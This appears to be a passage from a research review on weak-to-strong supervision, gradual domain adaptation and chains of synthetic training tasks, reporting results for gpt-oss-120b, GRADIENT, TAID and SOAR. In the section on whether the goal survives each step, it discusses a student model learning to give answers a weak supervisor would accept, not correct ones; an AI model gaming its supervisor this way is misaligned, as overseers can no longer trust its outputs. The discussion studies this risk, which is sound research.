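4. The method keeps the new problems that gpt-oss-120b solves in some of 8 attempts but not all.

The average accuracy of gpt-oss-120b over eight benchmarks, after training on different data, was:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 61.2% |
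| The whole collection | 62.3% |
| Real problems that it sometimes solved | 67.0% |
| Variations that a strong model wrote directly | 66.8% |
| *MagicBeanStalk* problems | 69.8% |

These scores come from answers of at most 16,000 tokens, the limit used in training. At 32,000 tokens, the lead over the untrained model shrank from more than 8 points to 1.5, so much of the improvement probably came from finishing sooner. But on a set of 47 harder problems, the lead was still 10.9 points at the longer limit.

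The answers came from a pool of strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and the original hard problems had known answers. When three other models checked a sample of the new mathematics problems, all three rejected 8% of the answers. This kind of ladder depends on models that can solve the problems at the top.

### Distances between supervisors and between tasks

Researchers can measure the distance between domains to estimate roughly how large a step will be before any training. They have no equivalent measure for supervisors. A supervisor's size is a poor guide to its usefulness, as the 4-layer assistant showed, and Bao and colleagues found that accuracy can mislead as well. In the parity experiments, checkpoints about half a million training steps apart ranged from useless to decisive.

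Disagreement between student and supervisor is easy to measure without true labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a result by Charikar and colleagues that ties the student's gain to its misfit, the amount by which it fails to reproduce the supervisor's labels. Under the conditions of that theory, a larger misfit indicates a larger gain, whereas gradual self-training relies on small distances.

Tasks can have a distance, but it depends on the model attempting them and how many tokens it is allowed. Lu and colleagues sorted problems into those a model never, sometimes or always solved. Switching to another model moved 32.3% of the problems to a different group. Allowing gpt-oss-120b 64,000 tokens instead of 16,000 cut the share it never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%.

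Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation*, defined a distance that takes this dependence into account. For an agent such as a simulated robot, the distance between two situations is

difference in reward + γ × W(next situations),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between what happens next in each case, given how the agent currently behaves, and γ reduces the weight of later events. The distance between two tasks is the average over their starting situations. It is difficult to calculate exactly, so in practice a simpler distance has to replace it, such as the straight line between two goals.

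### A shortest path

With that distance, the method, GRADIENT, can place collections of tasks along a Wasserstein geodesic. In a maze, the easy tasks start near the goal and the hard ones far away. Mixing the two collections in changing proportions would never produce a start in between, the fault Kumar and colleagues found with mixed digits. GRADIENT instead moves the starting points gradually outwards, and takes the next step only when the agent's reward passes a threshold. In simulated walking and object handling, agents learned faster with GRADIENT than with other ways of ordering the tasks.

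This is the closest match to gradual domain adaptation, and it works because a maze has positions between its start and its goal, whereas supervisors have no such positions between them. TAID does interpolate linearly between two sets of predictions, but when the teacher is weak, this moves away from the better model.

Mathematics and programming problems have no coordinates either, so researchers build chains by splitting or rewriting them. It is unclear whether the links between problems matter beyond providing problems of suitable difficulty. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared chains of easier and harder versions of the same programming problem with unrelated problems of matched difficulty. The chains gave modest gains under one training schedule, but the overall differences were marginal.

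Lu and colleagues found a larger effect in a controlled comparison. *MagicBeanStalk* reached 69.2% on four benchmarks, while variations written directly from the same starting problems reached 63.9%, although both sets had passed the same difficulty filter. The *MagicBeanStalk* problems were also more novel, so their advantage may have come from variety rather than from how they were produced.

### Does the goal survive each step?

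Label switching can make a smooth path end with the wrong labels. Similarly, a student can learn to give answers the weak supervisor would accept instead of correct ones. These two goals lead to the same answers on every task the supervisor judges correctly and differ only on harder tasks, so we cannot tell from the easy tasks which goal the student has learned. This is the same ambiguity as in "When do two endpoints fail to determine the path?".

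This problem doesn't arise in addition, because the same rule applies to 16-digit and 17-digit sums. The rule for multiplication stays the same too, but the majority vote used to check the answers tests only whether the models agree. If all five made the same mistake, it would pass the vote, much as swapped classes can pass IDOL's cycle test. GRADIENT receives a true reward at every stage, and SOAR measures its progress against true answers to the hard problems, so neither check is possible for tasks that nobody can mark.

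### New information in the added step

A real intermediate domain contains data that neither endpoint has. TAID's target adds nothing new because it combines the predictions of two existing models, just as GOAT combines two data sets. An existing medium-sized model, however, adds what it learned in its own pretraining, and a checkpoint from the teacher's training can provide information that the finished teacher's answers no longer show.

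Generated tasks can add information when something outside the model constrains them. For addition, a program supplies longer numbers and arithmetic determines the right answers. *MagicBeanStalk* draws on stronger models. SOAR's questions come from the model's own pretraining, but the true answers to hard problems determine which questions are worth keeping.

SOAR could be adapted to test the weak-to-strong case directly. The teacher would be rewarded only for progress on problems that a weak model can check, and the researchers would use the answers to harder problems only for the final score. Comparing that score with the original SOAR's would show how much the sequence of intermediate problems depends on having true answers to the harder ones.
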